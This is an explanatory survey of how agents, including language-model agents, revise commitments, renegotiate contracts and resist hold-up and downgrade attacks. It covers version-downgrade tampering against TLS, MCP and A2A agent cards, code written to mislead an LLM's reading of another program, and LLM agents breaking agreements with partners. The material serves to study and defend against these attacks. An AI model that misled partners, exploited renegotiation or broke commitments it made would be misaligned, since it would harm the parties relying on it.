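When a transition stalls, some agents can fall back on stopping and waiting for help, but others can't. Warehouse robots can usually stop, and so can agents waiting for a crashed coordinator during two-phase commit, though this may delay others. But a platooning vehicle that loses its radio link shouldn't halt on a motorway, and Finkbeiner and colleagues give banking systems and power plant controllers as examples of systems that have to keep running through an update.

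Under the hospital's safest transition, nobody can give medicine through the system until the tests have been examined, but a cancer patient may need a dose that day. The designers could let a named doctor authorise treatment after an hour's delay, but they would have to write that exception into the transition requirement. Otherwise the controller, following the requirement, will block the treatment.

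Waiting may also be safe for only a limited time. Suppose a drone's fallback is to hover until it receives a new mission. If its battery will last 10 more minutes and the flight home takes 4, it can hover for at most 6 minutes before it has to fly home. If wind makes the flight home too long, it has to land at the nearest clear site. Each fallback needs a time limit and another fallback to follow it, until the drone reaches a state it can stay in indefinitely, such as on the ground with its motors off.

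## Revising a commitment and informing those who depend on it

A drone that gives up its mission and lands is safe, but a customer may still be waiting for the package. An agent that can't or won't keep a promise has to settle what happens to the promise and warn the people and agents who rely on it, some of whom may have made promises of their own that depend on it.

### Who may change a commitment

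In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes the creditor y the condition p under the norms of the group G, which also settles disputes. If a supplier promises a café 18 crates of coffee through an online marketplace, the supplier is x, the café is y, the marketplace is G and the delivery is p. Singh lists six operations on a commitment.

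| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Binds the debtor | The debtor |
| Discharge | Fulfils the commitment | Normally the debtor, by bringing about p |
| Cancel | Withdraws the promise | The debtor, if the group's policies allow it |
| Release | Frees the debtor from the promise | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Makes another agent the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
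| Assign | Makes another agent the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group |

Singh holds that commitments are generally revocable and that the terms for revoking them matter as much as the terms for satisfying them. Many commitments depend on a condition, such as payment, so the timing of a cancellation also matters. In the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes, a debtor who cancels before the condition holds ends the commitment, but one who cancels afterwards violates it.

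Wei and colleagues give rules for three kinds of message that seem to cancel or revive a commitment but don't. If a colleague reports that the creditor no longer needs something, the agent should ask the creditor. If someone says that the promised action is impossible, the agent should check, because anyone can supply evidence but only some people can release the agent from its commitment. If the creditor has cancelled a request, a bystander can't revive it by saying "go ahead after all".

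### When a cancellation crosses a payment

Two agents can apply the same rules and still disagree about whether a commitment exists. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) gives the example of a bookseller who offers Alice a book for $12 and then cancels the offer. Alice pays before the cancellation reaches her, so she concludes that the bookseller owes her the book. The bookseller concludes that no book is owed, because the payment arrived after the cancellation was sent.

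The bookseller could avoid this by asking for Alice's approval before cancelling, but Chopra and Singh reject this approach because debtors would no longer be free to withdraw. Instead, the parties agree in advance which event takes priority. If payment takes priority, the bookseller must renew the promise when the money arrives. If cancellation takes priority, Alice must release the bookseller when she receives the cancellation notice. Creditors must also tell debtors when a promise's condition has come true, and debtors must tell creditors when they have kept the promise.

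Chopra and Singh prove that these rules keep agents *aligned*, meaning that whenever a creditor believes a commitment is in force, the debtor does too. They treat the reverse case, in which only the debtor believes it is in force, as harmless. The proof covers only moments when no message is in transit and every agent has sent the notices it owes.

It also assumes that every message arrives, in the order its sender sent it. Suppose cancellation takes priority and the network loses the bookseller's message. Alice pays and waits for a book that the bookseller doesn't intend to send. Giving payment priority prevents this failure, but Alice and the bookseller would disagree in the same way if the network lost the notice of payment.

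### Joint intentions

Agents that pursue a goal together may owe each other more than trading partners like the bookseller and Alice do. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, in which drivers merely follow the same rules, with a convoy, whose drivers have decided to travel somewhere together.

Suppose one driver in a convoy discovers that the bridge ahead is closed. If being in a convoy required only that each driver intend to do their own part, she could turn off without telling anyone. If it required every driver to keep that intention until they all mutually knew the trip was over, she would have to keep intending to cross a bridge she knows is closed.

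Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, developed a formal account of joint commitment that avoids both problems. It relies on a *weak achievement goal*, which Stone defines in lecture slides on the theory. A team member has such a goal for p if either:

- the member wants p, or
- the member believes that p is already true, impossible or irrelevant, and has the goal of making the team know this.

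A team is jointly committed to p if its members mutually believe that p is not yet true, mutually know that they all want p, and keep this weak goal until they mutually know that the effort is over. The driver can therefore stop heading for the bridge at once, but she must try to inform the others.

"Mutually know" here means common knowledge, which the drivers can't create over radios that may lose messages. In practice, the driver can repeat her message until every other driver has acknowledged it. She then knows that they all know, which is enough for each of them to act.

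If another driver's radio has failed, she never gets his acknowledgement, and he has no reason to doubt the plan. Her duty to keep trying does not help him, so the convoy also needs regular check-ins and a rule that a driver who misses several in a row stops and looks for the others.

### Conventions for reconsidering a promise

Jennings argued in *Commitments and conventions* that all coordination rests on these two concepts. Jennings defines a *convention* as a means of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. For example, a convention might require an agent to reconsider a commitment when it has reached the goal, when the goal has become unattainable, or when the reason for the goal no longer holds. A *social convention* also specifies whom the agent should tell when it revises a commitment.

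One of his examples is for networks with little spare capacity. An agent that drops a commitment always informs the agents whose work depends strongly on it, and informs those with a weaker dependence only if the network can carry the extra messages. This takes fewer messages than informing a whole team, and it suits agents that trade without sharing a goal. But the agent has to know who depends on it. The convention must also state how long to wait for an acknowledgement and what to do if none comes, because otherwise the convention fails when a single notice is lost.

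### A chain of three agents

Suppose the café (agent A) relies on the supplier (B), and the supplier relies on a haulier (C). The supplier has promised the café 18 crates by noon on Friday, and the haulier has promised the supplier a truck. The haulier, which has no agreement with the café, then withdraws.

The supplier needs to know that the truck isn't coming, and whether the haulier can't send it or has found a better-paid job. The café needs to know that its delivery is in doubt while it can still buy coffee elsewhere. The haulier needs to know whether the supplier has released it from the commitment.

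These needs set a deadline for the haulier's notice. Let T be the delivery time, a the time the café needs to make other arrangements, and s the time the supplier needs to look for another truck. If the supplier searches before it warns the café, the haulier must give notice by

**T − a − s**.

If a is 24 hours and s is 3 hours, the deadline is 9:00 on Thursday. Each additional agent in the chain would move the deadline earlier by its own search time. The supplier could instead warn the café immediately and then search, which would give the haulier until noon on Thursday. But if the supplier usually finds another truck, most of those warnings will be false alarms.

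The haulier's withdrawal is reported to the supplier and then to the café, but releases have to start with the café. If the supplier releases the haulier first, the supplier still owes the café a delivery that it may be unable to make. The supplier should not release the haulier until another haulier has agreed to do the job or the café has released the supplier. As long as the original haulier can still send the truck, this order ensures that no one is committed to something they cannot do.

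Singh's cancellation policies can enforce part of this order. A policy can let an agent cancel one commitment only after another has been cancelled. Under such a policy, the haulier could cancel its promise only after the supplier had cancelled its promise to the café. The policy would need a second exception for when the supplier has found a replacement.

If the truck has burned out, the haulier is already committed to something it can't do, and no order of releases can prevent that. The policy would make things worse, because the haulier would have to wait for the café, with which it has no dealings. The supplier should immediately replace the haulier's promise with one the haulier can keep, such as finding another truck or paying for one. The supplier can still keep its own promise as long as other trucks are available.

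Losing a message has different effects depending on which one it is.

| Lost message | Result |
|---|---|
| The haulier's withdrawal | The supplier relies on a truck that isn't coming |
| The supplier's warning to the café | The café doesn't buy coffee elsewhere |
| The café's release of the supplier | The supplier delivers coffee that nobody needs |
| The supplier's release of the haulier | The haulier sends an unnecessary truck |

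If a message releasing the haulier is lost, work is wasted, but if a withdrawal or warning is lost, somebody goes without coffee. A haulier that can still do the job should therefore consider itself bound until the supplier acknowledges its withdrawal. The supplier can also require the haulier to confirm by a set hour, and look for another truck if it hears nothing. The coffee will then arrive, though the supplier may end up paying for two trucks.

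However, silence from the supplier should not release the haulier. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) proposes a similar rule for payments that a bank handles through AI agents. If a deadline passes while a case is on hold, the bank refers the case to someone more senior, but nobody may release the payment just because the deadline has passed. If the bank can't tell whether a payment instruction arrived, it keeps the money reserved until it has checked. It also records the order of events, because an acknowledgement that arrives after a customer has withdrawn permission may refer to a payment the bank validly accepted beforehand.

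In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) suggests that each party keep a ledger of commitments and that both sign any important change. What the parties owe each other then depends on the two ledgers, not on whether a message was delivered. The last signature can still get lost, so the ledgers may differ for a while, but the parties can compare them once they are back in contact.

### A graph of commitments

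*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to teams of language-model agents without a central coordinator. An agent that delegates part of its work still owes the whole result to whoever asked for it, and has to monitor the part it delegated. In the chain, the supplier would remain responsible to the café for the delivery and would have to keep track of the haulier.

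Each commitment has a record with an identifier, a version number, the two parties, the result they want and the terms. It can be in one of nine states:

- *Requested*: one agent has asked and the other has no duty yet.
- *Agreed*: the other agent has accepted that version of the terms.
- *Detached*: the conditions for starting work now hold.
- *Executing*: work has started.
- *Discharged*: the requesting agent has checked the result and accepted it.
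- *Violated*: the requesting agent has verified a missed result or a broken constraint.
- *Cancelled*: the requesting agent has ended the commitment early.
- *Released*: the requesting agent has freed the other without recording a violation.
- *Expired*: the deadline has passed with the matter unresolved.

The *commitment graph* consists of these records and the links showing which commitment supports which. Each agent sees only the part that concerns it. If a supporting commitment fails, the agent that relied on it closes the record and can look for a replacement, while unaffected work continues. If a commitment ends, the agents close or release the commitments that supported it, under the terms agreed for each. This second rule gives the order worked out for the chain, from café to supplier to haulier.

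Under this scheme, the haulier can't end its commitment alone. It reports the problem, and the supplier checks the evidence and changes the record. "Cancelled" therefore means almost the opposite of Singh's "cancel", where the debtor itself withdraws.

Agents ignore duplicate messages and reject messages that refer to an outdated version of the terms. New terms apply only once both parties have agreed to them. The mechanism relies on the agents' own message system to deliver messages. Expiry prevents a lost message from keeping a record open forever, but it closes only the record and doesn't stop actions that may already be under way, such as a truck making a delivery.

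Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of 300 tasks that includes deliberate tool failures. They divided the tools among 16 agents so that none could finish a task alone. With the language model GPT-5.4, the mechanism scored 72.8 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other methods. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it scored 63.0, compared with 44.3.

The record-keeping accounts for much of the gain. With GPT-5.4, the score fell from 72.8 to 60.8 without the links between commitments, and to 56.6 without the life cycle. The agents changed their approach after 99% of tool failures, and 67% of those changes solved or avoided the problem, so they overcame about 66% of failures. By the same calculation, the next best method, AutoGen, overcame about 46%.

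Nguyen and colleagues also report that methods with a higher "responsibility" score do better on the tasks. Part of that correlation comes from how the scores are calculated, because task completion makes up a quarter of the responsibility score and most of the task score. The failures in these tests were tool errors, and all the agents had the same mission. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that withdraw for their own benefit, as the haulier might, or networks that lose messages.

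### Voting on the rules during execution

Two parties can revise a commitment between themselves, but changing a rule that binds a whole group requires a group decision. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) presents a way for agents to change such rules while operating under them. The agents may have competing interests, and nobody can inspect their internal workings.

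The *object protocol* is the set of rules for the agents' ordinary work. In the example, a chair lends a shared processor to one member at a time. The members can change three features of this protocol: how the chair picks the next user (four options), how many times in a row one member may have the processor (3, 6 or 9), and whether the user may run anything or only the type of application named in the request. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sets of rules.

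The members change them through a *meta protocol*, which in the example is a vote. A vote one level up can change the majority that the first vote requires. Designers can add more levels, but the rules of the top level stay fixed.

Artikis calls the steps that open a change the *transition protocol*. A member makes a proposal and another member has to second it. If nobody objects, the new rules take effect without a vote. Otherwise, the members debate the proposal and then vote.

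Artikis distinguishes the *power* to make a proposal from *permission* to make it. The group ignores a proposal from an agent without the power. If an agent has the power but not the permission, the proposal counts but the agent may face a penalty. In the example, an agent has the power if:

- it is an ordinary member and not the chair
- the proposed rules differ from the current ones
- no other vote on the same set of rules is under way
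- the proposed rules meet the group's basic requirements.

The last condition excludes three of the 24 sets of rules. These three give priority to members who request a particular type of application, but then let them run something else.

Permission depends partly on how far the new rules are from the old ones. A designer gives each option a number v and each feature a weight w. One possible distance between rules s and s′ is then

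d(s, s′) = Σ wᵢ |v(sᵢ) − v(s′ᵢ)|.

Suppose the designer numbers the limits of 3, 6 and 9 turns as 0, 1 and 2, gives the turn limit a weight of 1, and permits changes up to a total distance of 2. A member may then propose going from 3 turns to 9. If the proposal also moves the method of picking users by one place, and that method has a weight of 2, the total distance is 4 and the member may not propose both changes at once. But the group can make them one after the other, so the distance limit slows change without restricting which rules the group can eventually adopt.

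The new rules' expected benefit to the group must also exceed either a set minimum or that of the current rules. Artikis shows in a sample run how members can get round these limits. Two of six members want the chair to pick users at random, because they would probably get the processor sooner. This change needs a 75% majority. They first propose lowering the requirement to a simple majority, which passes by five votes to one. One of them then proposes random selection. Its expected benefit is too low for the proposal to be permitted, so the proposer loses the right to vote, but the change still passes by three votes to two. Under the old requirement it would have failed even with the proposer's vote, because four out of six is only 67%.

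### Obligations already in force

Artikis wrote the rules in a formal language and used a program called the Causal Calculator to prove several properties. For example, no agent is ever both obliged and forbidden to propose a particular change, and the rules always change if a chair with the power to do so declares that a vote has passed. These proofs apply to the particular weights and limits he chose.

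The proofs also treat the change of rules as a single step for the whole system. Artikis leaves aside how to distribute new rules to many machines, though he cites work by Serban and Minsky on a "convergence period" in which different enforcement devices apply different versions of the rules. The proofs don't cover this mixed interval.

The design also leaves open what happens to the effects of a rule after the group drops it. Suppose the rules let users run any type of job. A member requests the processor for type A jobs, gets it, and promises a customer outside the group to run a type B job. The group then votes to restrict users to the type they requested. Under Artikis's rules, the member keeps the processor, because an allocation lasts until someone changes it. But the member's permissions always follow from the current rules, so it may no longer request the type B job. The customer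 hasn't released the member from its promise, which the member now can't keep without breaking the rules.

The member is in much the same position as the supplier whose haulier withdrew, except that the group's vote removed what the member was relying on. Artikis notes that designers can specify whether dropping a rule also cancels its earlier effects, and mentions logics by Governatori and colleagues that can express either choice. Cancelling every effect breaks promises that agents made in good faith, but keeping every effect can leave a harmful permission in use until the job it allowed is finished.

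Under Singh's definition, a group may release commitments made within it, so the vote can also release promises between members. It can't release the promise to the outside customer, who had no vote and may not know about it. Before the vote, members should therefore report any outside commitments that depend on the old rule. The group can then let those jobs finish under the old rule, or delay the change until the customers agree to new terms.

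## How a party can exploit renegotiation

When members report their outside commitments before a vote, they also reveal which member the change would hurt most. An honest group uses that information to protect that member's customer, but a selfish member could use it to demand payment for its vote. Methods for changing an agreement usually assume that agents want the change to succeed and that only crashes, delays and misunderstandings can prevent it. But an agent whose owner has other interests may gain by reopening terms, stalling the change halfway or pushing everyone back to weaker terms.

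### Hold-up

*Hold-up* means reopening the terms of a deal after the other side has made an investment it can't recover. Transitions are prone to it because preparing for new terms often requires such an investment.

Suppose a buyer asks a supplier to switch to the buyer's own order system. The supplier has to spend 40 on software changes that are useless for other customers, then 10 on filling the order. The order is worth 80 to the buyer. They agree on a price of 65, so each expects to gain 15.

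Once the supplier has spent the 40, the buyer threatens to leave unless the price falls. The supplier can't get the 40 back either way, so they now bargain over 80 − 10 = 70. If they split that evenly, the price drops to 45. The buyer gains 35 instead of 15, and the supplier loses 5. A supplier that foresees this refuses to adapt its software, so neither side gains its 15.

A penalty for leaving can remove the buyer's temptation to reopen the deal. If the buyer would owe the supplier P for walking away, an even split gives a new price of 45 + P. The buyer gains from reopening the deal only if that price is below 65, so a penalty of 20 is enough. If the penalty is above 55, the supplier could do better by provoking the buyer into leaving, because filling the order earns it only 65 − 10 = 55 at that stage. The buyer could also pay for the software in advance, or the two could use a standard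 format that works with other customers.

Agents that share a goal don't need protection against threats to cancel. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes an early protocol, the contract net, in which an agent that had handed out a task could cancel it even after the other agent had done part of the work. The wasted work didn't matter to the other agent because it had no interests of its own. In a market, the same right to cancel would let a buyer carry out its threat without paying anything.

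### The gap between old and new safeguards

Suppose an online marketplace limits how much each buyer may owe, and plans to replace the limit with a credit check. Staff switch off the limit at 9:00 and switch on the check at 15:00. A buyer that knows the timetable and doesn't intend to pay can place all its orders at 9:01. So even if buyers seldom reach the limit on an ordinary day, the marketplace can't conclude that six hours without it is a small risk.

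Such a buyer may also be able to prolong the gap by withholding its confirmation, if the check starts only after every member has confirmed that it is ready. The marketplace could keep the limit until the check works. If the limit and the check conflict, it could ban purchases on credit from when the limit ends until the check works, much as the hospital could ban all activity between its old and new rules.

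A ban gives leverage to whichever member suffers least from it. A deadline reduces that leverage, but a member that prefers the old terms has a reason to stall if missing the deadline restores them. Where possible, the marketplace should choose a fallback that is worse than the finished change for every member that could cause a delay.

Commitments have a similar gap between when one party makes a commitment and when the other can verify it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If both do so before seeing the other's commitment, the demands are incompatible and neither successor can give way. Each system could commit to back down in that case, but it might worry that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

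### Forced downgrade

In a *downgrade attack*, someone makes two parties agree to an older, weaker version of their terms although both support a better one. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, must guard against this because its older versions allow encryption that attackers can break. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) defines the current standard.

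A client starts by sending the server a list of the versions it supports. An attacker on the network can delete version 1.3 from the list, so that the server takes the client for an old one. TLS 1.3 detects this in three steps:

1. The server chooses TLS 1.2, the best version left on the list.
2. Its reply includes a 32-byte random number. Because the server supports 1.3 but has agreed to something older, it replaces the last 8 bytes with a fixed marker. The marker consists of the letters DOWNGRD and a final byte, which is 1 for TLS 1.2 and 0 for anything older.
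3. The client, which did offer 1.3, finds the marker and ends the connection.

A server that supports nothing newer than 1.2 doesn't add this marker when it chooses 1.2, so the client can still connect to it. The attacker can't erase the marker unnoticed, because the server signs the random number together with its part of the key exchange. One older key exchange method has no such signature, so the marker gives no protection there.

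The marker matters only during an attack, so a server can omit it for a long time without anyone noticing. A Mozilla bug report describes a server that did so when agreeing to TLS 1.0 or 1.1. A Haskell TLS library on Hackage lets developers force an older version to test whether clients detect the marker.

This method detects tampering by an outsider, but it doesn't help when one of the parties prefers the weaker terms and falsely claims to support nothing better. A supplier might say that its software can read only the old order form, which has no field for a delivery deadline. The buyer may be unable to check this, so it should decide before the talks begin which versions it will refuse to use.

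In the June 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a protocol for language-model agents, the client proposes a version, and the server replies with that version or another one it supports. If the client doesn't support the server's choice, it should disconnect. Neither message contains a signed marker like the one in TLS, so MCP relies on the underlying connection to prevent tampering. A gateway that decrypts the traffic could therefore alter the messages so that the two sides use an older version.

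In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating tasks between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" describing what it can do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that version 1.0 uses signed cards to prevent impersonation. A signature shows who issued a card and that nobody has altered it, but an attacker could still present an old but genuine card, so clients also need a way to recognise outdated ones. Albayaydh and Zhao add that neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that a negotiation will be efficient or resistant to manipulation.

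### Leaving for a set price

Parties sometimes have good reasons to leave an agreement, because circumstances change after they sign. If nobody can leave, they may be stuck with a bad deal, but if leaving is free, they are exposed to hold-up. Sandholm and Lesser's compromise, the *levelled commitment contract*, sets a penalty for each side in advance and lets either side leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other.

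Sandholm and Lesser object to the alternative of listing what should happen in every possible event, because the list can become impossibly long and a party may lie about an event only it can observe. Under a levelled commitment contract, an agent that wants to leave only has to pay a penalty, so nobody needs to verify its reasons.

A contract that lets either party withdraw for a penalty can make a deal possible where a binding one can't. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a buyer expects another seller to offer a price between 0 and 100, and a seller expects another buyer to offer between 0 and 110, with every price in each range equally likely. On average, the buyer would pay 50 elsewhere and the seller would receive 55, so no binding price suits both. Sandholm and Lesser set the price at 52.5 and the penalties at 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The buyer's expected cost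 then falls from 50 to 45.8, and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to 61.7. Each can accept an unusually good offer from someone else, and the penalty compensates the other party.

The weakness is that each party may wait for the other to leave first. Suppose A and B have a contract that is now worth nothing to A. A could gain 20 by getting out of it, and the penalty is 8 for either side. If A has to decide first, it compares two options:

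- If A leaves, it earns 20 − 8 = 12.
- If A waits, it earns 20 + 8 = 28 if B leaves, which has probability p, and nothing if B stays.

A therefore waits if 28p > 12, which means p > 3/7, or about 0.43.

This can leave both worse off. Suppose p is 0.5 and B would lose 5 if the contract ended when B had no reason to leave. A waits because its expected gain from waiting is 14, compared with 12 from leaving. Half the time B stays, and A remains bound to a contract that is worthless to it. If A had left in those cases, A would have gained 12 and B would have gained 8 − 5 = 3.

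More generally, let g be A's gain from being free of the contract, a its own penalty and b the other side's. A leaves only if

g > (a + pb)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, A's gain would have to exceed 24, three times its penalty. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* calls such thresholds "inflated" and gives methods for calculating them. In the buyer and seller example, the seller decides first. An outside offer above 72.5 would cover the agreed price and the penalty, but the seller leaves the contract only for an offer above 87.

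Lower penalties make waiting less attractive. If both penalties were 2 and p stayed at 0.5, A would leave for any gain above 6. But penalties that low would not have stopped the buyer's hold-up, which required a penalty of 20 to prevent. The party that decides last has no reason to wait, because it already knows whether the other party has left.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that the best levelled commitment contract is never worse than a binding one when the parties decide in turn and outside offers have known limits. This is because the parties can always set the penalties so high that nobody leaves.

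### Punishments that both sides would cancel

A penalty deters a party only if that party expects the other side to insist on it. Suppose two agents deal with each other repeatedly, and in each round each agent can keep to the agreement or cheat. If both keep to it, each earns 3. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. To deter cheating, they agree that if either cheats, both will cheat in every later round.

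Carrying out this threat would cut both the cheater's and the victim's income from 3 to 1 in every later round, so after a breach both would do better to cancel the punishment and go back to earning 3. An agent that expects this can cheat, earn 5 once and then return to 3, so the threat doesn't deter it.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a stricter test in 1989. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if there is no situation in which all the parties would rather do what it prescribes for a different situation. Permanent cheating after a breach fails this test because both agents would rather act as if the breach had never happened.

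A punishment can survive renegotiation if the victim profits from it. Suppose that after a breach, the cheater must keep to the agreement for one round while the victim cheats. The victim earns 5 in that round, so it won't agree to skip the punishment. The cheater gains 2 from the breach and loses 3 in the next round. If income in the next round counts δ times as much as income now, the breach leaves the cheater worse off when 3δ > 2, or δ > 2/3.

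The cheater must also be willing to accept the punishment. Accepting it earns 0 now and 3 in the next round, while cheating again earns 1 now and delays the punishment by one round. The cheater therefore accepts if 3δ > 1, which is true whenever δ is above 2/3.

The penalty in a levelled commitment contract has the same strength, because B loses 8 if it excuses A. If A had to destroy the 8 instead of paying B, B would have nothing to lose by excusing A in return for a small favour. Similarly, suppose a fleet operator threatens to ban vehicles that activate a new rule late. Owners may doubt the threat if the operator would lose deliveries with each ban. A deposit that a late owner forfeits to the other owners is more credible, because they would lose money by waiving it.

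Two parties may also make a contract to influence a third. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) examines companies that take on debt to commit themselves to aggressive production against their rivals. If a company and its lender would both gain by changing the debt contract later, the rivals have less reason to believe the commitment. The paper finds that renegotiation can undermine the commitment when the company and lender have the same information, but not generally when one knows more than the other. It also describes debt contracts that survive renegotiation.

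### Programs that renegotiate

Renegotiation can also protect parties whose demands clash, as long as it doesn't reward whoever demands more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a setting in which each party leaves its decision to a program. The parties submit their programs at the same time, and each program can read the other's code.

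In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners meet only if both assistants choose the same slot, and a missed meeting is worth 0 to each. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each owner expects the other to give way, the first assistant may insist on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, so nobody meets.

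A *renegotiation program* contains a *default program*, such as "always choose slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. The replacement must be at least as good for both parties as the original. The program works as follows:

1. It reads the other program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it follows its own default.
2. Otherwise, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
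3. It applies both programs' replacement rules to that outcome. If they give the same result, it carries out its part.
4. If they give different results, it keeps to the default outcome.

If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each owner gets 1 instead of 0. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. In another example, two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory instead hold a lottery for it, with each side's odds equal to its odds of winning the war.

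DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that being willing to renegotiate need not weaken a party's position. A renegotiation program follows its default unless the other side agrees to the same replacement, in which case the result is at least as good as before. This argument requires each party to be certain that the other won't punish it for using a renegotiation program, by treating that program worse than it would treat the default alone.

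The parties might still want different replacements. In a more flexible version, each program lists every outcome it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks an outcome that appears on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, each party is willing to extend its list far enough to guarantee both a minimum payoff. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody can gain without someone else losing, party i's minimum is

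min uᵢ(a) over all a in E.

This is the least that party i would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example it is 1, which is what an owner gets by giving way completely. The guarantee rules out a missed meeting, but the owners may still end up with slot 3 when slot 1 or 2 would give one of them more without giving the other less. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for some beliefs, the parties get no more than this minimum.

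In a transition, the equivalent of slot 3 might be continuing under the old agreement. A buyer and a supplier that each insist on their own new order form could keep trading with the old one, as long as neither has retired it.

### Objections and replies

The proof depends heavily on the belief that the other side won't take advantage of the fallback. Suppose the first assistant always offers slot 3. The second owner gets 1 from either slot 1 or slot 3, so the second assistant can remove slot 1 from its list without making its owner worse off. The first owner then gets 1 instead of a possible 3. Without the offer, removing slot 1 would have risked a missed meeting.

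DiGiovanni credits this objection to Lukas Finnveden and accepts that the algorithm needs reworking. The likely repair is to offer the fallback only to a program that doesn't bargain harder because of it. If the second assistant removed slot 1, it would then lose slot 3. DiGiovanni expects the repair to be straightforward but hasn't confirmed this formally. It may fail if parties respond only to crude information about each other. For example, a party might bargain harder against anyone who uses a renegotiation program, without examining the details.

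Parties may also demand more because they know that failure will be less harmful, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. One proposed safeguard, *participation independence*, requires a party to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in renegotiation. Renegotiation programs satisfy this when the parties choose them independently. But a party could still demand 60% from everyone because it expects most others to take part, even though it would demand only 50% if it knew the other side would refuse. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, rules this out. Researchers have not settled whether this stricter condition is necessary.

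Real parties seldom commit at the same time, and a party that commits first may try to influence the other by announcing its demand. DiGiovanni mentions unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs to be checked more precisely.

Reading the other side's program is also difficult. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general method can verify how an arbitrary program will behave, and that comparing code can fail over trivial differences in wording. Many AI agents are neural networks, whose parameters other agents can't interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore write each agent's strategy as ordinary code and use a language model to work out what it does. This worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. But a language model's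 reading is approximate, and a hostile party could write code to mislead it.

A *surrogate goal* might reduce how much the parties have to verify. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that cares as much about preventing a substitute harm as about protecting its owner's real interests. For example, it might respond to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would to a threat to delete the company's database. If an extortionist threatens the file instead and carries out the threat, the company loses nothing. The extortionist needs a reason to choose the file, such as that threat being slightly easier to carry out, and must believe that the agent cares about it. DiGiovanni suggests that checking an agent's goal may be easier than checking how it would have responded to every possible strategy, but leaves this as an open question.

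Parties that can make binding contracts together can also replace their game with a better one that has the same structure. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers each choose to dare or swerve. The drivers could agree to choose at random who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to give way would refuse. In the replacement game, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this without a contract.

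| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the contract determines what they then do. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

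Each payoff under the contract is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers have no reason to choose differently. Neither driver does worse in any row, so both can accept the contract even if they disagree about who would have swerved. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements much more common.

The drivers have to sign before they choose. Likewise, a buyer and a supplier should sign such a contract before the supplier adapts its software. Once the supplier has spent the 40, the buyer could use that to demand better terms in the contract itself.

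## How language-model agents handle changed agreements

A buyer that reopens a deal does so knowingly, to get more. Language-model agents can also break an agreement that suits them, because they misjudge what a partner is doing or don't keep a promise. Researchers have studied this mainly with coding agents, since a computer can merge the agents' work and test the result.

Most of these experiments keep the terms fixed. They are still relevant because a team that can't follow one set of terms is unlikely to manage a change to another. In a few experiments, something changes while the agents work, such as an interface, the limits of an agent's task, a review rule or the meaning of a word.

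### Teams whose terms stay the same

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. The two agents in each pair had to add different features to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy, saw only its own assignment and could message its partner at any time. Software then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

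Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. But if every feature had the same independent chance of working, the two-agent rate would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four, both higher than the observed rates.

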